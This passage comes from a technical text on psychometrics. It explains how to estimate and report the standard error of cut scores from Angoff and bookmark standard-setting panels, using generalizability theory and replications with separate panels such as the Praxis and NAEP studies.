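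This time most of the reduction is real. If discussion reliably catches such mistakes, other panels will correct theirs too, and their final cut scores will be closer together than their first ones. The first-round figure of 3.5 is then too high for the panel's final cut score.

The ratings change differently in the two cases. When panelists correct a misunderstanding, a few make large changes for a reason they can state, and the mean often moves. When they drift toward the average, nearly everyone makes a small change and the mean stays the same. These patterns are not proof, because a forceful panelist can also move the mean and supply reasons. If one of the eight panelists in the earlier example had completely persuaded the other seven, the final spread would have been zero, but another panel might have followed someone much stricter or more lenient. If the persuasive member could be anyone,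 such panels' cut scores would vary as widely as those of single panelists, with a standard error of about 8 points instead of 2.85. Discussion can therefore make a cut score less precise than the average of the initial independent ratings.

### Rounds in bookmark and national assessment studies

The estimated standard error of a cut score does not always shrink over rounds. In *Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments*, Engelhard (2008) analyzed a panel of 21 that used a variant of the bookmark method to set three cut scores for Michigan's third-grade mathematics test. Over three rounds, the standard errors of the two lower cut scores changed little. The standard error of the highest, which separated pupils who met the state's expectations from those who exceeded them, rose from 0.15 to 0.25 on the model's scale, so the error variance nearly tripled.

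Engelhard's figures come from a Rasch model that treats a panelist's placement of each item in a performance level as a separate rating, so they are not directly comparable with the simple standard error. The figures may have risen because panelists moved their last marker toward the end of the booklet, which would leave few items above it for locating the boundary. A program that reported one standard error for the whole panel would have missed the rise, so programs with several cut scores need a standard error for each.

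*A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting* (Wyse, 2009) examines bias instead of spread, using data from a 2005 mathematics pilot study for the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The analysis assumes that each panelist has an intended cut score and defines bias as the distance between that score and the one the method produces. Bias can arise because no item lies at the intended point on the scale or because the panelist's ratings are inconsistent. For both the Angoff method and Mapmark (a version of the bookmark method), bias appeared to be a greater concern in the earlier rounds and at the basic cut score, the lowest of the three.

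The bias could greatly change the percentage of pupils above an individual panelist's cut score. Its effect for the panel as a whole was mostly small, except at the basic cut score with both methods and at the proficient cut score with Mapmark. These results are a good reason to adopt the last round's cut score, which probably reflects the panelists' intentions better than the first round's. They do not justify using the last round's spread as a standard error, because panelists can accurately express intentions that the group has changed.

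### Which round's spread to report

MacCann and Stanley checked how well the standard error calculated from the first round predicts the variation in final cut scores. About 80,000 students a year took the New South Wales tests in English and mathematics, and the curriculum did not change between 1998 and 2002. After adjusting for differences in test difficulty, they attributed most of the remaining variation in the final cut scores to the judging. They then compared the standard deviation of the adjusted cut scores over the five years with the average first-round standard error.

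| Lowest mark for | English, first-round estimate | English, observed | Mathematics, first-round estimate | Mathematics, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band 6 (highest) | 1.55 | 1.08 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Band 5 | 2.23 | 0.98 | 2.21 | 3.33 |
| Band 4 | 2.06 | 1.60 | 2.52 | 4.04 |
| Band 3 | 2.64 | 3.56 | 2.71 | 4.55 |
| Band 2 | 2.56 | 3.90 | 2.27 | 2.03 |

Averaged over the bands, the estimated and observed figures are both 2.2 marks for English, while for mathematics they are 2.3 and 3.2. The observed variation was larger than the estimate for five of the ten cut scores, so the first-round figure is a usable approximation but not a safe upper limit. Any single comparison is rough, since a standard deviation calculated from five values is typically off by about a third. Panelists also knew the previous years' published results, which may have kept the cut scores closer together than fully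 independent panels would have. By the last round the panelists' spread had fallen substantially in both subjects, so a standard error based on it would have been even further below the observed variation for the five cut scores that the first-round figure underestimated.

A program with one panel should therefore calculate the standard error of each cut score from the first round, and say so. It should also report the change in the mean and the final spread, labeled as remaining disagreement rather than as a standard error. The first-round spread comes closest to showing how much independent experts differ, but it includes misunderstandings that the panel may later have resolved. The final spread shows whether the panelists came to accept a common cut score. A wide final spread is a warning, because the panelists still disagreed after being encouraged to agree. For the eight panelists who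 moved halfway to their average, the report would give a cut score of 64 with a first-round standard error of 2.9, an unchanged mean, and a standard deviation that fell from 8.1 to 4.0.

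## Estimating the standard error with generalizability theory

The simple standard error uses only each panelist's cut score. Generalizability theory uses the full table of Angoff ratings, which also contains information about how much the items differ and how far panelists disagree about particular items. Researchers first estimate how much each source of variation contributes to a single rating, then calculate how much of it would remain in a cut score that averages many ratings. The resulting standard error depends on what would change if the organization repeated the standard setting, which could be only the panelists, both the panelists and the items, or the whole panel with its own discussion.

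### Splitting a table of ratings into components

In this invented example, three panelists estimate the percentage of borderline examinees who would answer each of four items correctly.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Cut score (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Panelist 2 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Panelist 3 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Item average | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 60 |

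The model treats every rating as the sum of the overall average, a panelist effect, an item effect and an interaction. For example, Panelist 2 rated item 2 at 90. The overall average is 60, and the averages for Panelist 2 and for item 2 are each 10 points higher, which accounts for 80 points. The remaining 10 points are the interaction, because Panelist 2 considers this item easier than the two effects predict.

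The variance of each kind of effect is called a variance component. The components are the panelist, item and residual variances from the intraclass correlation, but the residual is now called the interaction. Each panelist rates each item only once, so a researcher cannot tell how much of the interaction variance comes from settled opinions about an item and how much from slips and misreadings.

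Researchers estimate the components from mean squares. The mean square for panelists is the variance of their averages multiplied by the number of ratings in each average. Here the panelists' averages of 60, 70 and 50 have a variance of 100, and each comes from four ratings, so the mean square is 400. The item averages have a variance of 333.3 and come from three ratings each, so their mean square is 1,000. For the interaction, researchers square the 12 leftover amounts, add them to get 600, and divide by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1), or 6, which gives a mean square of 100.

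The mean square for panelists exaggerates the differences in their severity. Even equally severe panelists would have somewhat different averages, because one of them might happen to find several of these particular items easy. The researcher therefore subtracts the interaction mean square, and does the same for items:

panelist variance = (panelist mean square − interaction mean square) / number of items

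item variance = (item mean square − interaction mean square) / number of panelists

interaction variance = interaction mean square

In the example, the panelist variance is 75, the item variance is 300 and the interaction variance is 100.

### From the components to a standard error

These components describe single ratings, but a cut score is an average. Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives a simple rule for converting one to the other, which is to divide each component by the number of conditions it is averaged over. For *n* panelists and *k* items, the error variance of the cut score is

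panelist variance / *n* + interaction variance / (*n* × *k*) + item variance / *k*

and the standard error is its square root. The last term counts only if a repetition of the standard setting could involve different items. Researchers then call the items random. If every repetition would use the same items, the items are fixed and the last term drops out.

For the three panelists, the first two terms are 75/3 and 100/12. They add up to 33.3, so the standard error with fixed items is 5.8 points. The simple formula gives the same result, since the three cut scores have a standard deviation of 10 and 10/√3 is 5.8. The two formulas always match when the items are fixed, because the variance of the individual cut scores includes the panelist variance and the interaction variance divided by the number of items. If the items are random, the last term adds 300/4, and the standard error rises to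 10.4 points.

Generalizability theory is useful when items or panels might change, or when an organizer wants to know in advance how much a larger panel or a longer test would reduce the error. For one panel and one fixed set of items, it does not improve on the simple standard error. In Brennan's terms, a generalizability study estimates the variance components, and a decision study then applies them to a planned design. In his example of a writing test, essay prompts vary more than raters do, so adding prompts reduces the error faster than adding raters, and using more than three raters barely helps. *Rapid reliability assessment of Angoff standard setting* (Tavakol, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents an online tool that applies the theory to Angoff ratings, so organizers no longer need specialist software for these calculations.

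The model needs another term if panels differ in ways that the differences among their members do not explain. With *m* panels of *n* panelists each, the error variance with fixed items becomes

panel variance / *m* + panelist variance / (*m* × *n*) + interaction variance / (*m* × *n* × *k*)

The panelist variance now refers to differences within a panel. A complete model also has a term for disagreement between panels about particular items, which is divided by *m* × *k* and is usually small on a long test. With only one panel, *m* is 1, so the panel variance enters the sum undivided, however many panelists there are. Its size is also unknown, because the panel effect is the same for every member and cannot be separated from the overall average. Researchers need several panels to estimate it. *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results* (Clauser, Margolis and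 Clauser, 2014) analyzed a design of this kind.

Discussion turns variance among panelists into variance between panels. When the eight panelists in the earlier example each moved halfway to their average, the error variance calculated from their cut scores fell from 8.1 to 2.0. The other 6.1 became a panel effect with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which no one could have estimated from the final ratings. Applying generalizability theory to last-round ratings therefore produces the same misleadingly small standard error as the simple formula. Rounds cannot substitute for separate panels, since the same people judge again with more information each time.

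### Three standard errors for the same ratings

Suppose 10 panelists rate 100 items on a scale from 0 to 1, the proportion of borderline examinees who would answer correctly. The standard deviation is 0.06 for panelists and 0.15 for both items and the interaction. The variances are therefore 0.0036, 0.0225 and 0.0225, and the terms of the error variance are

- panelists: 0.0036 / 10 = 0.00036
- interaction: 0.0225 / 1,000 = 0.0000225
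- items: 0.0225 / 100 = 0.000225

With fixed items, the first two terms add up to 0.0003825. The standard error is the square root, 0.0196, or 2.0 points on a 100-point scale. With random items, the total is 0.0006075 and the standard error is 2.5 points. If the items are fixed but panels also vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the panel variance of 0.0009 brings the total to 0.0012825, and the standard error is 3.6 points.

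| | 10 panelists | 20 panelists | Unlimited panelists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items fixed | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Items random | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Items fixed, panel effect of 3 points | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Doubling the panel reduces the standard error by 29 percent in the first row, 17 percent in the second and only 8 percent in the third. Adding 10 panelists to the same panel looks worthwhile if the first row is correct, but if the third row is correct, they would be far more useful as a separate panel. The average cut score of two panels of 10 that never meet would then have a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.3 for one panel of 20.

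The interaction hardly affects the standard error in any of these cases. A panelist's opinion of a single item is as variable as the items themselves, but dividing the interaction variance by 1,000 ratings almost eliminates it. This fits the small gain in precision from Harrison's feedback.

### When the choice of items adds error

Whether to treat the items as fixed or random depends partly on purpose. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, write that no definition of a replication is universally correct, and that investigators must choose which sources of error to include according to how they will use the scores. Disagreement over this choice for cut scores goes back several decades. According to Ricker, van der Linden argued for placing the cut score on a scale that represents performance on all possible items, and Livingston and Zieky replied that Angoff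 panelists see only one form of the test and can judge only that form.

Treating items as fixed is right if the question is whether another panel would have set a different cut score for this test. But many programs set a cut score on one form and then use equating, a statistical adjustment for differences in difficulty, to find the corresponding score on later forms. If the panel misjudged the items on the first form in a way that it would not have misjudged others, the mistake carries over to every later cut score.

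Even with random items, only part of the item variance is error. A panel should set a lower cut score for a harder form, because a borderline examinee would earn fewer points on it. Clauser, Kane and Clauser (2019), in *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, argue that variation in the panel's average item ratings adds error only to the extent that it does not follow the items' actual difficulty. They estimated the share that adds error both on the probability scale that panelists use and after converting the ratings to the ability scale of a statistical model. The results differed somewhat, but in both cases they concluded that researchers should not simply ignore the item variance.

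A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each form is a random sample of 100 items from a large pool, and the panel's average ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points across items, as in the example above. The cut score will then vary between forms with a standard deviation of 15/√100, or 1.5 points. Suppose also that the borderline examinee's actual chances vary twice as much as the ratings, roughly what Wyse found for the medical imaging examinations. That examinee's expected score will vary between forms by 3.0 points. The error is the difference between the cut score and this expected score, and its variance is

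1.5² + 3.0² − 2 × *r* × 1.5 × 3.0

where *r* is the correlation between the average ratings and the actual chances. With *r* at 0.6, the value Bramley considers representative, the variance is 5.85 and the standard deviation is 2.4 points. Adding the panelist and interaction terms gives a standard error of 3.1 points, which is higher than the 2.5 points that resulted from counting the entire item variance as error. The reason is that panelists whose estimates bunch toward the middle do not lower the cut score enough for a hard form or raise it enough for an easy one. Test developers usually reduce this error by matching their forms in difficulty, which random sampling does not do.

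The term with *r* also matters for individual pass or fail decisions. Ricker reports that Brennan and Lockwood treated the error in a candidate's score and the error in the cut score as uncorrelated, and that Kane and Wilson objected in 1984 because both depend on the same items. If a form is hard, candidates' scores and the cut score should fall together, which protects candidates who happen to get that form. A negative correlation would mean that panelists expected most on the items candidates found hardest. In the example, an *r* of −0.6 would raise the standard deviation of the difference from 2.4 to 4.1 points. Kane and Wilson therefore regarded the covariance between ratings and item results as an important sign of how well panelists had estimated the cut score.

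### What the components look like in real studies

Brennan and Lockwood (1980) applied the theory to cut scores early on, in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*. They estimated how much each method's results could be expected to vary, and concluded that the differences between the methods might matter more than their apparent similarities. Their main concern was the restricted scale of the Nedelsky technique. On an item with four options, a panelist who crosses out none, one, two or three wrong answers implies that the borderline examinee's chance of answering correctly is 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 or 1.00, with no value possible between 0.50 and 1.00. Two panelists who believe the chance is 0.70 and 0.80 might therefore end up at 0.50 and 1.00, and the difference would appear in the panelist or interaction variance even though they nearly agree.

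The yes/no version of the Angoff method has an even coarser scale. *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute* (Park, 2022) examined its effect on the Korean Medical Licensing Examination by converting existing ratings. Fifteen panelists had given percentage estimates for all 360 items of the 2017 examination. Park converted each estimate of at least 50 percent into a yes and the rest into a no, so nearly identical estimates of 48 and 52 percent would become opposite ratings. Compared with the original ratings, the converted ratings had lower item variance, a larger interaction between panelists and items, and lower reliability.

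The conversion also raised the cut score from 63.5 to 88.8 percent. The standard errors were only 1.4 and 2.3 points, so neither reflects the 25-point difference between the cut scores. Generalizability theory can measure only the sources of variation that a study includes, and a rule that applies equally to every panelist and item does not vary within one study.

Park's most consequential finding is that the panelists' specialty was the main source of error variance, whether Park used the percentages or the yes/no conversions. The model grouped the panelists into four specialties: six in medicine, four in surgery, three in primary care and two in preventive medicine. The simple standard error of 1.4 points treats these 15 panelists as independent draws from a single population. If specialty explained all of their differences and a new panel might draw on four other specialties, the standard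 error would be about 3.4 points, because the panel would in effect contain four opinions instead of 15. If every panel had the same mix of specialties, differences between specialties would not make the cut score vary. The real figure lies between these extremes and depends on how the organizer recruits the panel. Fixing the mix in advance is an easy way to improve precision, but the cut score then depends on which specialties the organizer chooses to include and in what proportion.

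The theory can also help decide whether panelists must rate the entire test, which is slow and tiring when there are several hundred items. *Evaluating the Consistency of Angoff-Based Cut Scores Using Subsets of Items* (Kannan, Sgammato and colleagues, 2015) used generalizability theory to study cut scores based on only some of the items. In the worked example with 10 panelists and 100 fixed items, suppose the panelists rate a random 50. The subset may be easier or harder than the whole test, which adds an error variance of 0.0225 × (1/50 − 1/100). The standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.5 points, and with 25 items it would be 3.4. An organizer can reduce this increase by choosing a subset that resembles the full test in content and difficulty.

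These calculations assume that people judge an item the same way whether they see 50 items or 300. Buckendahl, Ferdous and Gerrow noted that the studies supporting this assumption had used simulated data, and tested it with real panels. One panel judged all 300 items of a licensing test, and an independent panel judged a random 150 of them. Both panels also used a second standard-setting method so that the researchers could check whether the panels were comparable. Based on the results, they advised caution about relying on subsets of items.

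### How many panelists a panel needs

Published recommendations for panel size vary widely. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites advice to use between 5 and 30 panelists, but also a calculation that at least 87 are needed. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how much error each author will accept.

The figure of 87 comes from Richard Jaeger's article *Selection of Judges for Standard-Setting* (1991). In the summary in *Insights into the Angoff method*, it is the number of panelists, drawn at random from a large pool, needed to be 95 percent sure that the cut score is within one test item of the pool's average. *Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments* lists the article among the classical methods, which use the standard error of the panelists' mean. On that basis, the number of panelists needed is

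*n* = (1.96 × *s* / largest acceptable error)²

If 87 panelists are needed for an error of one item, the individual cut scores must have had a standard deviation of about 4.8 items. With the same spread, an error of two items would require 22 panelists, and an error of three items would require 10. The figure of 87 therefore depends on how much the panelists differed and on the demanding tolerance of one item, so it is not a general minimum for Angoff panels. That tolerance is also much stricter on a test of 300 items than on a test of 30.

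Jaeger had used nearly the same tolerance elsewhere. Jaeger and Keller-McNulty (1991), in *Procedures for Eliciting and Using Judgments of the Value of Observed Behaviors*, a paper on tests of military job performance, suggest that the standard error should ideally be below half a raw-score point, but acknowledge that a panel large enough to meet this ideal might be too expensive or otherwise impractical. With a spread of 4.8 items, 87 panelists give a standard error of 0.51.

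*How Many Raters Should Be Used for Establishing Cutoff Scores with the Angoff Method?* (Hurtz and Hertz, 1999) applies generalizability theory to ratings from eight licensing examinations and recommends 10 to 15 raters, as do Zieky and Perie. This range is a reasonable compromise, but it does not follow from the formula. In the worked example with fixed items, the standard error is 2.8 points with 5 panelists, 2.0 with 10, 1.6 with 15 and 1.4 with 20. An organizer has to decide when the improvement no longer justifies another expert's time.

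The simulation in *Insights into the Angoff method* led to similar advice: about 15 panelists for a test of at least 80 items, and at least 20 for a test with fewer than 15 items. Short tests need more panelists because the simulated panelists made a separate random error on every item, and a short test has fewer errors to average out. The simulation also drew each panelist's severity independently from a distribution centered on the correct value, so panelists could not share a bias and larger panels were bound to approach that value.

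Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Z standard-setting method to estimate the minimum number of panelists*, also arrived at 10 to 15 panelists, but by a different method. They drew 1,000 random panels of 5 to 25 people from 31 senior clinicians at a hospital in Taiwan. The clinicians had used the method proposed by Shulruf and colleagues, which places the cut score between the average answers for a clear fail and a clear pass. With 10 panelists, they were at least 90 percent confident that the cut score was neither a clear fail nor a clear pass, and with 15, at least 95 percent. A cut score that meets this criterion could still differ by several points from another panel's, so the criterion does not ensure precision. Because all the simulated panels came from the same 31 clinicians, the study could not show whether clinicians at another hospital would have set a different standard.

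None of this advice accounts for a panel effect. With a panel effect of 3 points, increasing the number of panelists from 10 to 15 in the worked example reduces the standard error only from 3.6 to 3.4.

### Comparing the error with the standard error of measurement

A standard error of 2 points in the cut score may be trivial on one test and serious on another, so several of the limits described earlier are set relative to the test's standard error of measurement. Jaeger and Keller-McNulty explain that the variances of the two errors add, so a cut-score error that is small compared with the measurement error barely increases the total.

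| Standard error of the cut score as a share of the standard error of measurement | Increase in the combined standard error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 41 percent |
| One half | 12 percent |
| One quarter | 3 percent |
| One tenth | 0.5 percent |

Jaeger and Keller-McNulty report that panels of 20 to 30 brought the ratio closer to one tenth than to one half for the National Teacher Examinations, which tested prospective teachers in the United States.

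This standard was harder to meet for the Korean medical examination, because its 360 items measured candidates precisely, with a standard error of measurement of 1.99 points. The standard error of the cut score was 1.43 points, or 72 percent of that, and including it made the combined error 23 percent larger than the standard error of measurement alone. It met Norcini's limit of two items in a hundred but not Cohen's limit of half the standard error of measurement. With the same spread among panelists, Cohen's limit would have required about 31 panelists, and Jaeger's limit of a quarter about 124.

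These limits also treat the two errors as interchangeable, although only an error in the cut score affects every candidate in the same direction. In the Korean data, 9.1 percent of candidates would have failed with a cut score of 63.5, compared with 7.7 percent if the cut score were one standard error lower, a difference of about 45 people out of roughly 3,260. Programs can calculate this difference from their own score distributions, and a licensing board can interpret it more easily than a ratio of two standard errors.

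### How uncertain the estimated standard error is

The variance components are estimates, and the panelist variance, usually the most important for a fixed test, is estimated from very few people. Having a hundred items does not help much, because 10 panelists still provide only 10 examples of how severe an expert can be. The table shows 95 percent intervals for the true standard error, assuming that individual cut scores follow a normal distribution. It treats the items as fixed and covers panels whose estimated variance components match those in the worked example.

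| Panelists | Estimated standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 to 7.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.6 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.1 to 2.0 |

With five panelists, the true standard error could be almost three times the estimate. A small panel therefore produces a less precise cut score, and its ratings also give a poor estimate of that imprecision. An organizer with data from earlier panels for the same examination can estimate the standard error more reliably by pooling the variance estimates, if the panels followed the same procedure.

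With few panelists, the estimated panelist variance can even be negative. In the earlier table of five items, Panelists A and C both had a cut score of 65, so the panelist mean square is 0. They ranked the items in opposite orders, and the interaction mean square is 850. The estimated panelist variance is therefore (0 − 850)/5, or −170. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. The standard error then comes from the interaction alone and is √(850/10), or 9.2 points, whereas the simple formula gives zero. Generalizability theory gives the more sensible answer here, even with fixed items, because two people who disagree so strongly about individual items probably reached the same cut score by luck.

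Even a well-estimated standard error describes only the typical error over many panels, not how far a particular panel's cut score is from the average. In the simulations for *Insights into the Angoff method*, where the true cut score was known, the spread within a panel explained only 5.1 percent of the variation in how far the panels' cut scores were from the true one.

Estimates of a panel effect are even less precise when an organization convenes only two panels. The 95 percent interval for the standard deviation of their cut scores runs from less than half the estimate to about 32 times the estimate. Even if the two panels agree, the panel effect could be negligible or large enough to dominate every other term in the model.

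## Repeating the standard setting with separate panels

An organization can observe a panel effect directly by repeating the standard setting and comparing the cut scores. Some conditions stay the same in every repetition, however, and the comparison measures only the error from those that changed. For example, if two panels use the same performance level description, comparing their cut scores cannot show how much a cut score depends on who wrote the description.

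### Four ways to repeat a standard setting

The National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017), a review of the cut scores for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, distinguishes repetitions with the same panelists, items and method from repetitions in which one or more of these change. Researchers have used four designs to repeat a standard setting.

| Design | What usually stays the same | What can differ |
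|---|---|---|
| One panel split into groups | Recruitment, training, performance level description | Members, discussion |
| Two panels recruited alike | Recruitment, method, sometimes the description and facilitator | Members, discussion |
| Fully independent panels | Test and method | Members, recruitment, description, facilitator, discussion |
| Same panelists on a second occasion | Members and most of the procedure | Memory, mood, careless slips |

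Splitting a panel is easy because the organizer invites one set of people, trains them together and sends them to separate rooms. Many bookmark studies use a weaker version of this design, in which panelists hold their discussions at small tables. Lee and Lewis have applied generalizability theory to the standard errors of bookmark cut scores, and the tables matter in such an analysis because panelists who talk to one another no longer give independent judgments. Suppose 20 panelists sit at four tables of five. The tables' average cut scores are 60, 64, 67 and 73, and the individual cut scores at each table have a standard deviation of 4. If the organizer treats all 20 panelists as independent, the standard error is 1.4 points. Treating each table as one observation gives a standard deviation of 5.5 for the four averages and a standard error of 2.7, about twice as large. Even the larger figure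 leaves out anything that affected all four tables, such as the way the facilitator explained the task.

Fully independent panels would capture much more of the error. Two organizations would each recruit their own experts, write their own description and run their own meeting, sharing only the test and the method. Such studies are expensive, and a large difference between the panels would be hard to trace to any one cause.

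### What two panels can show

Most organizations that repeat a standard setting convene only two panels. Brennan (2002), in *Estimated Standard Error of a Mean When There are only two Observations*, proved that the standard error of their average is half the difference between the two cut scores. Suppose the panels set cut scores of 60 and 66. Each is 3 points from the average of 63, so the squared distances add up to 18, and dividing by one (the number of panels minus one) leaves 18. The square root, 4.2, is the standard deviation, and dividing it by √2 gives a standard error of 3.0.

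The same steps work for any difference *D*. Each cut score is *D*/2 from the average, so the squared distances add up to *D*²/2. The standard deviation is *D*/√2, and dividing it by √2 gives *D*/2, the standard error of the two panels' average. If the organization adopts one panel's cut score and uses the other panel only as a check, the standard error is *D*/√2, or 4.2 points in the example.

Brennan wrote the proof in the 1990s for the testing organization ACT, which was setting cut scores for the National Assessment. Two groups of raters had each judged a different half of the items, so the difference between their averages reflected the choice of items as well as the choice of people. When two panels each judge the whole test, half the difference between their averages includes no error from the items.

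The two cut scores lie exactly one standard error above and below their average, so Brennan calls the range between them a 68 percent confidence interval for the true average, assuming a normal distribution. That percentage would be correct if the standard error were known, but here the standard error is estimated from the same two cut scores. The range covers the true average only if one cut score falls above it and the other below. Each is equally likely to fall on either side, so this happens in two of the four possible combinations, which makes the range a 50 percent interval.

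With two panels, an interval must extend 1.84 standard errors in each direction for 68 percent confidence and 12.7 for 95 percent. If the panels set cut scores of 60 and 66, the 95 percent interval runs from 25 to 101, which excludes only scores below 25 on a 100-point test. Adding a third panel narrows the interval far more than adding any later one. The last column below assumes that the panels' cut scores have a sample standard deviation of 3 points.

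| Panels | Standard errors needed for a 95 percent interval | Distance from the average to each end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 27 points |
| 3 | 4.3 | 7.5 points |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.7 points |

Half the difference also tends to be too small. It averages only about 80 percent of the true standard error over many pairs of panels, because small differences are more common than large ones. An organization that has pairs of panels for several similar tests can correct for this and pool the results to get a much more trustworthy estimate than any single pair could give.

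### Two panels for each Praxis test

The best-known program of this kind is for the Praxis tests, which many US states require new teachers to take. ETS, the testing company that runs them, traditionally held a separate standard setting for each state. *Setting Standards on The Praxis Series™ Tests* (Tannenbaum, 2011) describes a newer approach in which several states nominate educators together. ETS divides the nominees into two comparable panels of up to 25 members each, which meet separately, often in the same week. Both panels use the Angoff method with two rounds. They see no performance data because they meet before anyone takes the test.

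For 16 tests, Tannenbaum calculated half the difference between the two panels' final cut scores. These values ranged from 0.43 to 2.14 points and averaged 1.29, so the panels were between 0.9 and 4.3 points apart. Half the difference tends to underestimate the standard error. After correction for this, the average standard error is about 1.6 points for the mean of two panels and 2.3 for a single panel. These errors are small for a procedure that depends on expert judgment.

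Tannenbaum concluded that other panels would recommend comparable cut scores, because all 16 values were below 2.5. He credits this limit to *Evaluation of the standard setting on the 2005 grade 12 national assessment* (Sireci, Hauger and colleagues, 2009), which examined a mathematics test for school pupils. A limit set as a fixed number of points does not transfer well between tests, because an error of 2.5 points is 5 percent of the range on a 50-point test but less than 1 percent on a 300-point scale. The effect of such an error on pass rates also depends on how many candidates score near the cut.

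The rule is also too easy to meet with one pair of panels. If the true standard error of their average were 5 points, twice the limit, half the difference would still fall below 2.5 about 38 percent of the time. It is much stronger evidence that all 16 pairs met the rule, because the chance of that would have been less than one in a million if the true standard error had been 5 points for every test.

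The main limitation of the Praxis studies is how much the two panels shared. The first panel splits into two or three subgroups that each draft a performance level description, and the whole panel then reconciles the drafts. ETS allows about two hours for this work. The second panel receives the finished description instead of writing its own. Its members discuss it and, for each statement, write two or three indicators, which are signs that a teacher has the skill. The same researcher leads both panels and can explain to the second how the first arrived at its wording.

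Tannenbaum is open about this choice. The studies were meant to test whether a second panel would reach a similar cut score with the same procedure and description, and they show that it usually would. They cannot show what would happen if the second panel wrote its own description or worked with another facilitator, so the 1.29 points do not include variation from either source. The facilitator would also have known the first panel's cut score before the second panel met, and might have unintentionally influenced its discussion.

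More of the procedure varied in the older state-by-state studies, and Tannenbaum notes that cut scores for the same test sometimes differed widely among states. State boards can change what a panel recommends, so those differences may reflect more than the panel effect. In 13 states that had held their own studies, the adopted cut scores differed from the panels' recommendations by about 5 scaled points on average, compared with about 1 point in the multistate studies.

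Tannenbaum and Kannan (2015), in *Consistency of Angoff-Based Standard-Setting Judgments*, found similar consistency in nine pairs of teacher-licensing panels of 14 to 23 members each. According to *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, the paired panels differed very little in their item judgments or cut scores. If these panels also shared a description and a facilitator, the results have the same limitation as the earlier ones.

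### Why the spread within one panel is a lower bound

With three panels, researchers can estimate the panel variance separately for each test, although still not very precisely. In their replication study, Clauser and colleagues collected Angoff ratings from six standard-setting exercises with three panels in each. The panel effect was negligible in some exercises, but in four of the six it made up a large part of the total error variance. They concluded that the variability within one panel is best treated as a lower bound on how much the cut score would vary if the exercise were repeated.

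In the error formula, variance between panels can only add to the error estimated from a single panel. A program with one panel and a within-panel standard error of 2.0 points can therefore report that the standard error of its cut score is probably at least 2.0, but it cannot give an upper limit.

The exercises with negligible panel effects are weaker evidence of stability than they may appear. Suppose each exercise had three panels of 10, and the true panel effect was exactly as large as the error from differences among panelists. In about 39 percent of exercises, the estimated panel variance would still be zero or negative because the panels' cut scores fell close together by chance. Two such results in six exercises would be unremarkable even if the panel effect was this large in all six.

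The lower bound has two exceptions. First, discussion can correct misunderstandings, so the first-round spread may overstate the error in the final cut score. Second, the organizer may give every panel the same mix of people. Suppose each panel must have five practitioners, who would all set a cut score of 70, and five academics, who would all set it at 60. The ten cut scores have a standard deviation of 5.3, and the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points, yet every panel with this mix would recommend 65. Real practitioners do not agree so perfectly, but balancing the panels still removes some of the variation that the formula counts. This may partly explain why the Praxis panels, which ETS deliberately made comparable, differed so little.

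### Twelve pairs of bookmark panels

Panels differed more when they had to define an unfamiliar threshold. The National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP JSS Technical Report* covers studies in which panels used the bookmark method to set the National Assessment score at which a twelfth-grade student counts as academically prepared for college or for training in one of five occupations. Loomis explains in *A Study of “Irrelevant” Items* that the Board knew the method well but had never set a cut score for this purpose. Each subject and destination had two panels of 5 to 10 people, and each panel's cut score was the median of its members' final cut scores.

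| Preparation for | Mathematics, panels A and B | Difference | Reading, panels A and B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College courses | 201, 189 | 12 | 290, 304 | 14 |
| Automotive technician | 167, 171 | 4 | 308, 294 | 14 |
| Licensed practical nurse | 177, 193 | 16 | 307, 288 | 19 |
| Pharmacy technician | 174, 176 | 2 | 321, 299 | 22 |
| Computer support specialist | 165, 185 | 20 | 292, 307 | 15 |
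| Heating and cooling technician | 177, 172 | 5 | 289, 292 | 3 |

The paired panels' cut scores differed by 12 points on average. Half the difference was below 2.5 in only 3 of the 12 cases, even though the rule comes from an evaluation of cut scores on an earlier version of the same mathematics assessment. Some differences were also large enough to change which occupation appeared more demanding. In mathematics, panel A placed the cut score for practical nurses 12 points above the one for computer support specialists. Using panel B's cut score for computer support specialists with panel A's for practical nurses would have reversed the order.

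These studies also directly test how well the spread within panels predicts the differences between them. For every round, the Governing Board published the average distance between the panelists' cut scores and their panel's median. If the cut scores are roughly normally distributed, that distance can be converted into a standard error for the median. The first two figures below come from averaging the squared standard errors over all 24 panels, and the third comes from the differences between the paired panels.

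| Basis of the estimate | Standard error of one panel's cut score |
|---|---|
| Spread within panels, final round | 4.3 points |
| Spread within panels, first round | 8.2 points |
| Differences between paired panels | 9.8 points |

The final-round spread understates the error by more than half. The first-round spread comes close, which supports calculating the standard error before panelists have influenced one another. With only 12 pairs, the 95 percent interval for the last figure runs from about 7 to 16 points, which includes the first-round estimate but not the final-round one.

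The college-preparation panels are the clearest example. In the first round of the mathematics study, the members of both panels were on average 15 to 17 points from their panel's median. By the third round, the average distance had fallen to 3 points in one panel and 5 in the other, but the two medians were 12 points apart. Anyone who saw the close agreement within only one panel would have had little reason to doubt its cut score.

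The feedback may have contributed to this. After the first round, the organizers gave panelists real students' test booklets, mostly with scores near their own panel's provisional cut score. Such feedback helps a panel refine its judgment but gives it little reason to move toward a different level that another panel might have selected.

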